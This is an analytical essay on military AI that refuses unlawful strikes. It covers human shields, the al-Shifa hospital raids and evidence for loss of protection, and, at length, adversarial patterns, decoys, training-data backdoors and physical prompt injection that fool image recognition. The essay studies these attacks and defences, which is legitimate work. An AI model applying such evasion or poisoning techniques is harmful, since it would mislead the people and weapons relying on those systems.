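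These findings cover attacks on troops, not whether the Taliban used more shields after the rules changed, so they cannot settle whether restraint encourages shielding. They do show that a refusal can be less harmful than it seems at the time, because a strike that kills a family may lead to an ambush the next month. The benefit depends on a long war among people who can choose sides. It would have been much smaller in Mosul, where IS shot people who tried to leave and soldiers were fighting from house to house, and it would have come too late for the troops facing the snipers.

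### What a consistent machine adds

Human commanders already face shields, and they respond differently from one another. In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), Daniel Statman, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues gave proportionality decisions to legal and moral experts in 11 countries, military officers in two, and members of the public. The experts and officers, unlike the public, responded well to the factors that ought to matter, but neither group came reasonably close to agreeing among themselves. In a later article, *In Bello Proportionality*, the researchers argue that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give commanders practical guidance.

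This is alarming for civilians, because whether a family lives may depend on which commander is on duty. It also makes shields less reliable for the enemy. If half of all commanders would attack despite 11 captives, 11 captives save the launcher only half the time, and a twelfth or thirteenth adds a little more protection. The machine attacks when there are 10 captives and always refuses when there are 11, so 11 captives protect any launcher from every unit that runs the same software.

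Consistency has advantages. A machine would not raise its limit after a bad week of losses, and investigators could check afterwards whether it had applied the same standard in poor and rich districts. But whoever programs it must choose one standard for thousands of strikes, and experts disagree about what that standard should be. If the standard is too permissive, people will die everywhere the machine is used, rather than only in one reckless commander's sector.

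The Iraqi troops who found 51 civilians in a house on 5 March stopped shooting, stayed nearby and went in the next day, an option that none of the rules in the table includes. A headquarters AI that refuses an order could be built to support this approach by reporting how many people it has counted and where, and by suggesting a smaller weapon, a delay or a ground assault. The approach would still need soldiers willing to take the risk, and the force that took it in east Mosul lost at least half its strength. A missile in its last seconds of flight has no such options, so for targets that an enemy is likely to shield, someone has to decide before launch how many captives may die.

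## Al-Shifa Hospital and the loss of protected status

Captives in a building remain civilians whatever the fighters around them do, but the building can lose its protection and later regain it. An AI that refuses to attack hospitals therefore needs current information about what people are doing inside them. This was very hard to establish at al-Shifa, the largest hospital in Gaza. Israeli forces raided it in November 2023 and again in March 2024, saying that Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that governed Gaza, was running military operations from it. Outside investigators have confirmed only part of Israel's claims.

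### How a hospital loses its protection

Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, a hospital loses its protection only if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian work, to commit acts harmful to the enemy. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2025) gives the examples of housing able-bodied fighters, storing arms and running a command post.

*Attacks on hospitals during the escalation of hostilities in Gaza* (2024), from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), lists things that look military but do not end a hospital's protection. Staff may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, and sentries may guard the building. Small arms taken from the wounded may stay there until someone hands them over, and wounded fighters may receive treatment. So a rifle detected by a camera in a hospital is not proof that the hospital has lost its protection.

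Even after a harmful act, the attacker must usually give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and may attack only if the warning goes unheeded. The time limit gives whoever is misusing the hospital a chance to stop, and gives its managers a chance to answer a false accusation. The main exception is that troops under fire from the building may shoot back at once.

The hospital must also meet the ordinary definition of a military objective, and the attack must be limited to the part that does. Patients and medical staff inside keep their own protection, so proportionality and precautions still apply. A strike at time t is therefore lawful only if

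H(t) and W(t) and M(t) and P(t)

where H means that the harmful use is continuing, W that a warning has gone unheeded or that circumstances ruled one out, M that this part of the hospital is a military objective, and P that the strike passes the tests of proportionality and precautions. Any of the four can change within hours.

### The raid of November 2023

On 27 October 2023 Daniel Hagari, the Israeli military's spokesman, said the military had "concrete evidence" about al-Shifa. He said five hospital buildings were directly involved in Hamas activities and stood above tunnels from which Hamas directed rocket attacks and commanded fighters. He added that people could enter the tunnels from inside the wards. The military also accused Hamas of holding hostages at the hospital and stealing its fuel.

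About 50,000 displaced people were sheltering at Al-Shifa in early November. Israel had cut off electricity and fuel to Gaza, and the hospital's main generators had stopped on 21 October. A small generator for intensive care ran out of fuel on 11 November. Israeli forces soon surrounded the hospital, with about 600 patients inside. According to Human Rights Watch, the hospital's administrators said that 40 patients died between 11 and 17 November, largely because of power cuts. OHCHR reports that strikes and other attacks on and near the hospital grounds killed at least 25 Palestinians between 3 and 17 November, including three medical workers.

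On 13 October, Israel had ordered everyone in northern Gaza to leave, and on 8 November it repeated that time was running out. Reuters' *After days-long siege, Israeli forces enter Al Shifa Hospital* (2023) reported that Israel also told medics to send patients elsewhere, and that it said Hamas had blocked its offers to evacuate babies and supply 300 litres of fuel. The Israeli government says it also specifically warned in November that all military activity in the hospital must stop.

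Only this last warning resembles what the Convention requires. An order to evacuate doesn't tell fighters what to stop doing, and it may not help patients either. In *Treatment of detainees and hostages and attacks on medical facilities and personnel* (2024), a UN Commission of Inquiry examined evacuation orders at four hospitals, including al-Shifa, and found that nobody could carry them out safely. Some orders gave staff only a few hours to move hundreds of patients.

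Israeli troops entered al-Shifa on 15 November and left on 24 November. They published images of about 12 rifles, some grenades and vests, and a tunnel shaft in the north-east of the grounds. The tunnel ran beneath the surgery building, where it joined two small bathrooms and two empty rooms. The Washington Post's *The case of al-Shifa* (2023) mapped the tunnel from the military's footage. None of the five buildings Hagari had identified appeared to connect to it, and the newspaper found no evidence that anyone could reach it from the wards. Hagari said the fighters had removed their equipment before the troops came.

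### What outsiders could confirm

Hamas called the accusations "a campaign of blatant lies", and senior hospital staff told the UN Commission that their hospitals had only treated patients. US intelligence largely supported Israel's account. In an assessment declassified in January 2024, US agencies said they were confident that Hamas and another armed group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, had used the complex and sites beneath it to house command infrastructure, store some weapons and hold at least a few hostages. AP's *US intel confident militant groups used largest Gaza hospital* (2024) noted that this did not fully support Israel's claim that al-Shifa was the central node for the groups' activities. The agencies did not disclose their evidence. They also believed the fighters had largely left days before the troops arrived, according to *US believes Hamas used Al Shifa, evacuated before Israeli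 operation*.

The New York Times later examined classified Israeli material. According to a summary in Daily Alert, the evidence suggested that Hamas had used the hospital for cover and stored weapons inside it. The tunnel was at least 700 feet (about 210 metres) long, and soldiers had found bunkers and a room wired for computers along a stretch beyond the hospital. Ynetnews reported that Israeli and Qatari officials told the Times that the November truce required the troops to leave, so they may not have finished searching.

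The UN Commission confirmed that there was a tunnel and shaft on the grounds, but could not verify that anyone had used them for military purposes. It also confirmed that armed men had brought two hostages to the hospital, along with stolen Israeli military vehicles, on 7 October, the day Hamas attacked Israel. Hamas said the hostages had needed treatment; one had visible injuries. The Commission found no evidence of a military presence in the maternity ward or intensive care unit, which Israeli forces shelled in November. According to Human Rights Watch, the Israeli military later said it believed that fighters had used the buildings but not the tunnels.

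Investigators could not verify Israel's claims about al-Shifa, but the claims may still be true. The Commission sent Israel nine requests for information and access and got no reply. It concluded that the hospital was still protected when Israel attacked. That conclusion is reasonable if the attacker has to show that protection has lapsed, but it doesn't establish that Hamas never used the site. OHCHR was more cautious and called for further investigation. Hamas probably used al-Shifa for some military purpose at some point, but the public evidence does not establish that it ran the headquarters Hagari described, or that any military use was continuing when the troops went in.

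Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, told The Washington Post that the missing element was "the fourth dimension, which is time". If US intelligence was right that Hamas used the hospital and then mostly left, al-Shifa may have lost its protection in October and regained it by 15 November. Michael Schmitt noted that the law judges attackers on what they expected when they planned and carried out the operation. Commanders who reasonably believed the fighters were still there would have some defence. But Adil Haque said misuse five weeks earlier had no bearing on whether the operation was legal.

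### The raid of March 2024

Al-Shifa partially reopened in January 2024, and by mid-March about 7,000 people were there. Israeli forces raided it again on 18 March, "by surprise" in their spokesman's words, because "senior Hamas terrorists" were using it to command attacks. Surprise helps forces catch a commander, but it is hard to achieve if the hospital is warned first.

Human Rights Watch accepts that soldiers may enter a hospital temporarily to search it, without interfering with treatment. That right is a possible defence, but it does not permit shelling the wards. On 17 March, Israeli forces said that patients and staff did not have to leave, but the next day they ordered everyone to leave immediately. A doctor said that soldiers shot and wounded four health workers near the entrance, and that staff had to move about 180 patients after the troops threatened to fire on their floors.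 The World Health Organization (WHO) said at least 21 patients died.

The hospital was in ruins when the troops left on 1 April. OHCHR could not determine who had caused the damage, because Palestinian groups said they had fired mortars at Israeli troops nearby. Searchers reportedly recovered at least 80 bodies, some with catheters still attached, from three mass graves in the grounds.

This time the UN Commission documented exchanges of fire on the hospital premises and found that both sides had violated the hospital's special protection. Hamas and Islamic Jihad denied fighting inside. Israeli officials' counts of fighters killed ranged from about 40 to 170. A witness told reporters that the two groups had offices there for their civilian agencies, and that police and civil defence workers were there to collect their pay when the raid began. OHCHR thought the weapons in Israel's photographs,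 mostly a few small arms, did not necessarily show that anyone had directed attacks from the hospital.

An attacker can also change a hospital's status by occupying it. Human Rights Watch warns that this can make the hospital a military objective. Hamas released footage of Israeli soldiers launching a surveillance drone from al-Shifa's roof. A defender's AI that refused every strike on a hospital would also protect those soldiers.

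### Schools and cultural property

Schools are ordinary civilian objects, so they become targets if their use makes them military objectives. Attackers don't have to give the special warning required for hospitals, but they must still warn civilians who may be affected unless circumstances do not permit it. The Safe Schools Declaration, a non-binding political commitment that governments launched in Oslo in 2015, goes further. Under its guidelines, armed forces should not use functioning schools, and should consider all feasible alternatives before attacking a school that the enemy is using. Neither Israel nor the United States had endorsed the declaration when the war in Gaza began.

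The UN Commission of Inquiry verified one case in which Hamas used a school in Gaza for military purposes (*Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry*, 2025). A video Hamas released in July 2024 showed fighters placing at least two bombs in the Anas Bin-Malik boys' school in Gaza City to ambush Israeli troops, and later detonating the bombs. An AI that always spared schools would have refused to strike the fighters while they prepared the ambush, even if nobody else was there.

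A separate treaty, the 1954 Hague Convention, forbids armies to attack cultural property, or to use it in ways likely to expose it to destruction, unless military necessity "imperatively requires" an exception. A 1999 protocol narrows that exception by allowing an attack only if the site's function has made it a military objective and no feasible alternative offers a similar advantage. Israel has joined the Convention but not this protocol.

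In Gaza, Israeli forces seized the Al-Mat'haf hotel, which displayed a private collection of antiquities, and put up a reserve brigade's flag inside. Later footage showed severe damage from bulldozing and fire. Israel gave no justification, according to the UN Commission. (Lawyers could still dispute whether a hotel's private collection is important enough for the Convention to cover it.)

| | What permits an attack | Warning | Who must decide |
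|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Harmful acts outside its humanitarian work, in a part that is a military objective | Due warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate | No rank specified |
| School | Use that makes it a military objective | General duty to warn civilians, if circumstances permit | No rank specified |
| Cultural property, under the 1999 protocol | Function that makes it a military objective, and no feasible alternative | Effective advance warning, if circumstances permit | Normally a battalion commander or above |

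Proportionality and precautions apply in all three rows. A single "protected" label in a database would lose the differences between them.

### A fixed list and a persuadable machine

The simplest machine that refuses orders never attacks anything on a no-strike list. An officer in a hurry cannot override the list. But like the uneditable list considered for MinAI, it also blocks lawful attacks on buildings that have lost their protected status, so an enemy can shield a command post from the machine by putting it in any building on the list.

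Israel's military took a softer approach to heritage sites. By December 2023, its archaeology officer had added sensitive sites to the army's mapping systems, with guidance to consider ways to minimise damage when operations required dealing with one. This avoids false refusals only because the mapping systems don't block any operations.

Letting an operator tell the machine that a hospital has lost protection creates the opposite problem, because the machine could drop a valid objection on the basis of an unsupported claim. If it had accepted Hagari's briefing of 27 October, it would have stopped objecting to strikes on five hospital buildings that later showed no visible connection to the tunnel. Israel also said that Hamas used more than 85% of Gaza's major medical facilities for terrorist operations, but gave the UN Commission no evidence for the figure. A single entry based on that claim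 could remove most hospitals from the list of protected sites.

An operator may not need to allege harmful use to get a machine to allow a strike. Israel called schools it had struck "former schools" in several statements, although many of the schools it hit were sheltering displaced people. A closed school is still a civilian object, but a machine that looks up "school" might allow the strike because of the word "former".

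An operator's statement is evidence, but its strength depends on how often operators would make it if it were false. Suppose there is a 20% chance that fighters are using a hospital. If fighters are there, officers who want to strike the hospital will say 90% of the time that it has lost its protection, and if not, they will still say so 60% of the time. Their statement multiplies the odds by 90/60, or 1.5, which raises the chance from 20% to only about 27%. An intercepted call that would turn up in 60% of cases where fighters are there and 5% of cases where they aren't multiplies the odds by 12, which raises the chance from 20% to 75%. The machine should ask for the intercept and check that it has not already counted the same call under another name.

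### What the machine would need

A better machine would refuse by default and lift the refusal only when given a complete and recent record. The last column of the table shows how much of such a record the public evidence about al-Shifa would fill for 15 November 2023.

| Entry | What it must contain | Al-Shifa, from public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful act | What people did, with a source independent of the officer requesting the strike | Israel and US intelligence assert command use; the UN Commission confirms only a tunnel and shaft |
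| Place | The exact part of the complex | Israel named five buildings; The Washington Post found no visible link to the tunnel |
| Time | When someone last observed the act, and when the entry expires | No published time; US intelligence believes most fighters left days earlier |
| Warning | Its text, recipient, deadline and any reply | Israel says it gave a specific warning; OHCHR's account mentions no deadline |
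| Expected harm | Who is inside, who cannot move, and what keeps them alive | About 600 patients, including premature babies and people on dialysis |

On this evidence, a machine asked to strike the hospital should have refused. Israeli commanders had classified intelligence that could have filled some of the gaps in it, and they sent in soldiers, who could check what was there before firing.

The record has to identify the place precisely, because labels can be wrong. In February 2024 the Israeli military announced a tunnel linking a hospital to Israa University, which it had demolished the month before. The UN Commission compared the maps and found that the place marked as Israa was a campus of Al-Azhar University. It suspected an attempt to justify the demolition afterwards.

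The time stamp matters because evidence of use goes stale. If p₀ is the chance that fighters were there when someone last looked, and they stay for an average of τ days with a constant chance of leaving, the chance that they are still there after t days is

p(t) = p₀ × e^(−t/τ)

Suppose p₀ is 90%. If a mobile command team stays five days on average, the chance that it is still there falls to 74% after one day, 33% after five days and under 0.1% after five weeks. If a group uses a wired bunker for 100 days on average, the chance is still 63% after five weeks. These numbers are invented, and the formula ignores fighters who come back, but the example shows why the same expiry date cannot suit every kind of use. OHCHR faults Israel for not explaining how continued attacks on hospitals were still justified when there was evidence that command functions and launch sites in Gaza kept moving.

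A warning can also become outdated. Israel says it gave a warning in November 2023. Its troops then occupied al-Shifa, so whatever Hamas had been doing there must have stopped, at least for a while. That makes the old warning a poor basis for an attack in March 2024. But a machine that required a new warning for every episode would be easy to exploit, because fighters could fire from a hospital, stop when the warning arrived, and start again the next day. An army could issue a warning that also covers renewed use within a stated period, although the Convention sets no such period.

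Simply requiring a reason before a machine attacks a hospital would have some value. On 21 November 2023 a shell, most likely Israeli according to OHCHR, hit al-Awda Hospital in northern Gaza and killed three doctors and a patient's companion. OHCHR knew of no Israeli allegation that armed groups were using that hospital. Anyone ordering a machine to attack it would have had no alleged harmful act to cite. The requirement would not have helped if the shell was aimed at something else.

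### Where the facts would not be enough

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone saw the same intelligence. Israel treats all members of Hamas, including its civilian wing, as legitimate targets. OHCHR holds that civilians are protected unless they take a direct part in hostilities. The two would therefore disagree about a hospital office where Hamas administrators pay police officers. A machine would have to follow one of these positions.

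Physical evidence can leave the same problem. In June 2025 Israeli soldiers showed reporters the room, in a tunnel beneath a hospital in southern Gaza, where Israel said the Hamas commander Mohammed Sinwar had died after its strikes. In The Irish Times' *Tunnel underneath a hospital in southern Gaza reveals death site* (2025), a reporter called what was in the tunnel "one of the war's biggest Rorschach tests".

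Lawyers can also disagree about how much warning is reasonable. A day may be enough for people who can walk, but not for patients on ventilators with no other hospital to take them. If the attacker has cut the fuel supply or closed the road, a longer deadline may achieve nothing. The record could include the number of ambulances available, but someone would still have to decide whether to wait for them.

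Proportionality is just as hard to judge. OHCHR found it difficult to see how attacks on mobile command centres could justify so many deaths and so much damage to hospitals. It also counted the later deaths of people who could no longer get treatment. A senior US official told The Washington Post that the November raid was "very precise and targeted". Geoffrey Corn, the former army lawyer, said that Israel's failure to find what it had predicted justified scepticism but was "certainly not conclusive", because the test is whether its assessment was reasonable at the time.

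A machine can check whether the warning reached anyone, whether the deadline has passed and how old the last sighting is. It should refuse if any of these answers is missing. Even if it has them all, a named commander should make the disputed judgments and record the reasons, including how many patients the commander expects to die when the power fails.

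## Patterns and decoys that fool image recognition

A machine with a complete and recent record on a hospital can still refuse a lawful strike because it misidentifies an object in its camera image. An enemy can cause this with an adversarial pattern, a marking that means nothing to a person but makes a recognition system misidentify the object. If a pattern made a missile classify a rocket launcher as an ambulance, the missile would break off its attack even though nobody had painted a red cross on the launcher. Researchers can sometimes hide a car from an overhead camera, and they have made an AI describe a tank as an ambulance by altering a digital photograph. There is much less evidence that anyone can make a recognition system mistake a real military vehicle for an ambulance from the air.

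### Why a meaningless pattern can change the answer

Engineers train a modern recognition system on thousands of labelled pictures until it usually gives the right label. They don't specify what a tank looks like, so the system may rely on details that no person would use. Jonathan Kwik, one of the lawyers who devised the false medical convoy, writes in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024) that such a system may cope with a snowstorm but fail because of a bumper sticker. Military systems are especially vulnerable to such failures because labelled pictures of infantry fighting vehicles are much scarcer than pictures of dogs.

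Small changes can also add up. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers. Suppose a simple recognizer multiplies each number by a weight wᵢ and adds the results to get a score for "ambulance". Changing each number by a small amount δᵢ changes the score by

Σ wᵢδᵢ

If each of the 150,000 changes raises the score by only 0.0001, the score rises by 15 in total. That could be enough to change the label, while a person would see the same picture. Real recognizers are more complicated, but small changes can add up in them too. A camera would lose such faint changes in a printed pattern, so the pattern has to alter a small part of the scene a great deal instead.

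### Hiding a tank or turning it into an ambulance

An attacker may want the system to overlook an object, give it any wrong label, or give it one particular wrong label. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) expect a hidden or randomly mislabelled road sign mostly to disrupt a self-driving car, whereas a stop sign misread as a speed limit could make it speed up.

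The kind of misclassification an enemy must cause to stop a weapon depends on the weapon's rule for striking. MinAI, the proposed software that aborts an attack when it detects something protected, would not abort because it misclassified a launcher as a tree. The enemy would have to make it classify the launcher as something protected, such as an ambulance. Requiring a weapon to confirm a military target before it strikes is safer for civilians, but it also makes the weapon easier to stop, because a much cruder pattern can keep it from recognizing the launcher as military.

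The number of labels a system can assign also affects how often a labeling error makes it refuse a lawful attack. If the only labels are "military" and "civilian", any change to a tank's label changes it to "civilian". With a thousand labels, a random error will seldom give the tank a protected one.

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, measured how much harder it is to make a model give a chosen answer than any wrong answer. Working at Thales, a French defence company, they slightly altered 1,000 photographs and asked each of four small, openly available vision-language models (models that can answer questions about pictures) to describe them. In one test, any wrong description counted as a success. In the other, the description had to match a second photograph, chosen at random. The ranges below cover three strengths of alteration.

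| Model | Any wrong description | The chosen description |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision | 99.8% | 41% to 47% |
| FastVLM | 99.4% to 99.8% | 26% to 30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 94% to 98% | 9% to 25% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93% to 97% | about 2% |

In a separate demonstration, Granite-Vision described a picture of a tank as an ambulance, although the picture looked unchanged to a person.

The chosen-description rates may be low partly because the pairs were random. Turning a dog in a meadow into a bedside lamp is probably harder than turning one large vehicle into another. But the attackers also had big advantages, since they had full access to the part of each model that processes images and changed the pictures after the camera had taken them. An enemy who can edit the pictures inside a missile has already broken into it and may not need to make a target look like an ambulance.

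In the earlier strike example, the enemy disguised 200 lawful targets. A disguise that worked 47% of the time would cause about 94 false refusals, while one that worked at Phi's lowest rate, 1.6%, would cause about 3.

### The turtle and the stop signs

Fooling image recognition is harder with a real object than with a digital image, because the angle, distance and light keep changing. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) showed that it was possible, using a 3D-printed turtle with a patterned shell, photographed 100 times from many viewpoints. A standard image classifier from Google labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, something else wrong in 16, and a turtle in only 2. It labelled a patterned baseball an espresso 59% of the time. It recognised unaltered copies of both objects every time. The researchers had picked the labels "rifle"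 and "espresso" at random and designed the patterns to produce them, with full access to the classifier.

In the same year, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign for *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). Their classifier misidentified it as another sign of their choosing in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the frames they filmed from a moving car.

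Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, then ran two widely used detectors on the project's pictures and videos. Both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Unlike a classifier, which labels a picture already cropped to the sign, a detector has to find the sign in a whole street scene. It rarely frames the sign exactly, so the pattern varies in size and position. Lu and colleagues suspected that this variation disrupts the pattern, and they knew of no physical object that could fool a detector.

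Within a year, researchers produced patterns that did fool detectors. *ShapeShifter* (2018) fooled one of the same detectors, Faster R-CNN, with changes that a person would probably notice. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) confirmed that the original method was not enough to fool detectors, then made them miss real stop signs and see ones that weren't there. Lu and colleagues were therefore right about the original signs. Their objection still matters because a missile looking for a launcher needs a detector, and a success rate measured on neatly cropped pictures is weak evidence that a pattern would fool one.

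### Patterns seen from the air

Results vary in recent studies of how well printed patterns work on cars seen from above. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) printed patterns and filmed a real car from above. In their best outdoor tests, the detector's score for the car fell to between 20% and 34% of its normal value. The arrangement that worked best on a computer was not the best outdoors. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect, with a printed pattern cutting an unprotected detector's confidence to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

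Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, found a much smaller effect. They simulated roof decals that a real printer could produce and tested them on 13 set-ups, including four detectors. They compared each decal with an ordinary one of the same size, because covering part of a car can confuse a detector whatever the decal looks like. Against the detectors, the patterned decals' success rate was never more than 2.6 percentage points higher than that of the ordinary ones.

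The patterns did better against some models that label every pixel of an image, but they worked only from certain positions. Against one such model, the decal succeeded 69% of the time from 19 to 30 metres up and under 4% of the time from 50 to 63 metres. Across all heights, it succeeded 29% of the time from almost directly above and never from more than 60 degrees to the side. A test with printed decals found no effect, but it was too small to rule out the success rate of about 12% that the simulation predicted.

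One reason for the weak results is that a single decal had to work on every vehicle and from every position. When Shrestha and colleagues fitted a separate pattern to each of 24 pictures, all 24 patterns succeeded, while the general-purpose decal succeeded on only 10 of those pictures. Differences in detectors, camera heights and pattern sizes probably also explain part of the gap between this study and the other two.

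A pattern that works only within 30 metres is of little use against a fast missile. At 250 metres per second, a missile covers that distance in 0.12 seconds, so it could hardly turn away even if the pattern fooled it. A sharper camera would pick up the pattern from further away, and the pattern would have much longer to fool a small drone hovering over a vehicle.

All three studies were about hiding cars, not making them look protected. Military camouflage research mostly has the same aim. *VFACamou* (2026) describes clothing meant to hide soldiers from drones' detectors and from human observers. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) builds patterns from a fixed set of camouflage colours, but explicitly does not claim they would conceal anyone in the field.

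### Infrared cameras and models that can read

Changing to an infrared camera does not remove the problem. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a pattern that made image-recognition models label people in infrared pictures as zebras, giraffes, elephants and a frisbee. In one picture, the model gave the label "zebra" with 92% confidence. Such arbitrary errors would stop a weapon that has to confirm that its target is a soldier before firing, but would give MinAI no reason to abort.

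Zimmer and colleagues used near-infrared light, which people can't see but many cameras can, to reliably make image recognition mistake a traffic sign for another sign of their choice. Earlier infrared attacks that didn't use costly projectors had caused only arbitrary errors. The success rate of Zimmer's attack reached 100% in some real-world tests, including from a car moving at up to 30 km/h. This would be harder to do with a launcher under a net, because road signs are flat and have standard designs.

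Vision-language models can also be misled by written words, because they can read. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) misled 10 such models by putting text on physical objects, without any access to the models. The best success rate was 98%, and the attacks still worked well when the distance, angle and light changed. The tests covered question answering, planning and navigation, but not targeting, and companies have since released newer models. Still, words may be a more practical way than a pattern to make a model give a chosen answer. An analyst looking at the same picture could also read the words, and would probably wonder why they were there.

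### Kwik's six uses

*Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Kwik, Lieber Institute, 2024) lists six reasons to fool an enemy's AI. For each one, the table adds what the AI has to get wrong and whether the trick would itself be an attack under a test Kwik proposes.

| Purpose | What the AI has to get wrong | Is the trick an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Hide troops or equipment | It fails to see a target | Normally no |
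| Make troops look legally protected | It gives them a protected label | Normally no |
| Cause friendly fire | It takes its own side for the enemy | Yes |
| Turn weapons on civilians | It takes civilians for fighters | Yes |
| Make a lawful strike look excessive | It sees civilians who aren't there | Normally no |
| Make an army lose faith in its AI | Almost anything | If the deceiver could foresee harm |

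For the second purpose, Kwik imagines soldiers whose patterned sunglasses make an autonomous tank classify them as ICRC staff. In this clear example of a forced refusal, the tank holds fire, and the soldiers walk up and destroy or capture it. The soldiers display no emblem, so a witness could not photograph one as evidence.

The soldiers may not even know why the sunglasses work. Kwik points out that they cannot see the tank's label, only that it doesn't shoot. It may have read them as Red Cross staff, as farmers or as nothing at all. This could matter in court, because it is harder to prove that people meant to abuse a protected status if they never knew the machine had given it to them. (Kwik doubted in 2024 that fooling a machine could be perfidy, though the later article on the false convoy, of which Kwik was a co-author, takes the broader view.)

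An enemy might produce the false ICRC label more reliably by corrupting the AI's training data. The system could then behave normally in tests and give the false label only when a particular trigger appeared. Kwik cites an experiment in which a tampered number-reading program answered "8" whenever one extra pixel appeared in the corner. The enemy would need access to the training data, which developers sometimes provide by using public collections of pictures or hiring outsiders to label them. The Pentagon, for example, used online gig workers to label images for a drone project.

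An attack meant to make an army lose faith in its AI needs the least precision. In Kwik's fictional example, an occupying army's sentry guns shoot dozens of villagers who are carrying toy turtles home from market. The army withdraws all its guns, and learns only weeks later that the enemy had designed the turtles so that the guns would mistake them for rifles. Kwik notes that random errors are often enough to make an army shut a system down, and Zini and colleagues could cause such errors more than 90% of the time.

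An army whose AI kept refusing lawful strikes might withdraw it or switch off the refusals. Patterns that fool image recognition could push commanders towards either step faster than painted crosses could. A painted cross shows up in the pictures the weapon sends back, so analysts can tell which refusals it caused. With a pattern, they may see only an ordinary lorry with odd markings and start to doubt every refusal.

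### When fooling a machine is an attack

Under Kwik's test, putting up a sticker is legally an attack if the deceiver intended the violence that followed or could reasonably have foreseen it, even though the sticker itself hurts nobody. The deceiver must then obey the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions as if firing the weapon. Handing out the turtles was therefore an unlawful attack on civilians using someone else's guns.

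Whether a deceiver could foresee civilian harm matters most when they only want the enemy to miss. During the Second World War, Britain fed Germany false reports that drew its bombs onto civilian neighbourhoods. Presumably the British wanted to protect military targets, not to destroy homes. If someone did the same to an AI today, Kwik would call it an attack whenever the harm was reasonably foreseeable. Under the Oslo Manual, an expert statement of the law, the weapon's owner is generally responsible unless the deceiver meant to cause the harm. Kwik's rule protects civilians better, because even a careful owner may be unable to spot the deceptive pattern before the weapon misfires. Owners must still monitor their systems and guard against tricks they can foresee.

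A forced refusal is normally not an attack under this test, because it makes the weapon less violent. Kwik mentions a broader reading that would include tricks that seriously damage an enemy's military capacity. Kwik's reasoning also seems to make a forced refusal an attack if the deceiver could foresee that a missile turning away from a launcher in a town would land on a street.

### Wooden launchers and car tyres

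Armies can build decoys that look real on camera without knowing anything about AI. In August 2022, The Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of the American HIMARS rocket launcher. A Ukrainian official said the copies had drawn at least 10 Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. They only had to look real to the Russian drone crews searching for launchers.

Russia has covered the wings of parked bombers with car tyres. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer-vision models struggle to recognise an aircraft with tyres on its wings. This plausibly explains the tyres, but it doesn't show how many aircraft they saved.

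The wooden launcher attracts a missile and the tyres may hide a bomber, but neither makes an AI refuse an order because it looks unlawful. An enemy could cheaply try to cause a refusal with a red cross on a sheet, which is illegal, or an ordinary civilian lorry, which may not be. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) similarly argues that designing an adversarial sticker for a stop sign takes far more effort and expertise than putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down. An enemy would need a special reason to prefer an adversarial pattern, such as wanting its own troops and any passing journalists to see nothing suspicious.

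Inexpensive tricks also change quickly. Kwik describes how Ukraine developed acoustic sensors to find low-flying Russian drones, Russia made the drones quieter, and Ukraine then adjusted its detection software. Patterns would probably go through the same cycle, and a pattern fitted to one version of an AI might fail after the next update.

There appears to be no confirmed public case of a pattern making a military object look civilian to an AI on the battlefield. Kwik's six uses are also hypothetical. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that it has never happened, because an army that had found a working pattern would keep it secret, and the army it had fooled might do the same. If a weapon merely fails to strike, both sides may assume it malfunctioned.

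### What the defences achieve

Using several sensors is the obvious defence, but how much it helps depends on how the system combines their results. Suppose that a disguise fools each of two sensors half the time, independently, and that each sensor recognises a real ambulance 90% of the time. If the weapon refuses when either sensor identifies an ambulance, the disguise works 75% of the time, up from 50% with one sensor. If both sensors must agree, the disguise works only 25% of the time, but the weapon spares only 81% of real ambulances, down from 90% with one sensor. The sensors may also not fail independently. *CDUPatch* (2025) describes a single pattern designed to defeat both visible-light and infrared detectors, and its tests included real vehicles filmed from drones.

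Training a system on examples of attacks, known as adversarial training, has had mixed results. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) found that vehicle camouflage still succeeded 75.6% of the time against a detector trained this way. The method can also make a system worse at its ordinary work. Wang and colleagues cite accuracy losses of up to 20% on normal pictures and, for one defence, a 36% fall on a standard measure of detection.

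The paper's own defence works better. It trains the detector to ignore the background and to cope with random patches on cars, so it needs no examples of real attacks. It raised the detector's confidence in recognising a car with the printed pattern from 0.01 to 0.75, and confidence stayed above 0.90 on normal pictures. But the main tests used a fixed camera over a street, and the defence had a drawback when motion blurred the picture, as it might for a missile. The defence is also meant to stop an attacker from hiding a car, so the result doesn't show that it would stop the detector from mistaking a launcher for an ambulance.

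Another approach is to look for the pattern itself. Zimmer and colleagues built a detector for their infrared attack that scored up to 99% on F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. Wang and colleagues warn that attackers can design new patterns to get past such detectors. A weapon also needs a rule for what to do when it finds a pattern. If it refuses whenever it detects something suspicious, the enemy can make it refuse by making the pattern more conspicuous.

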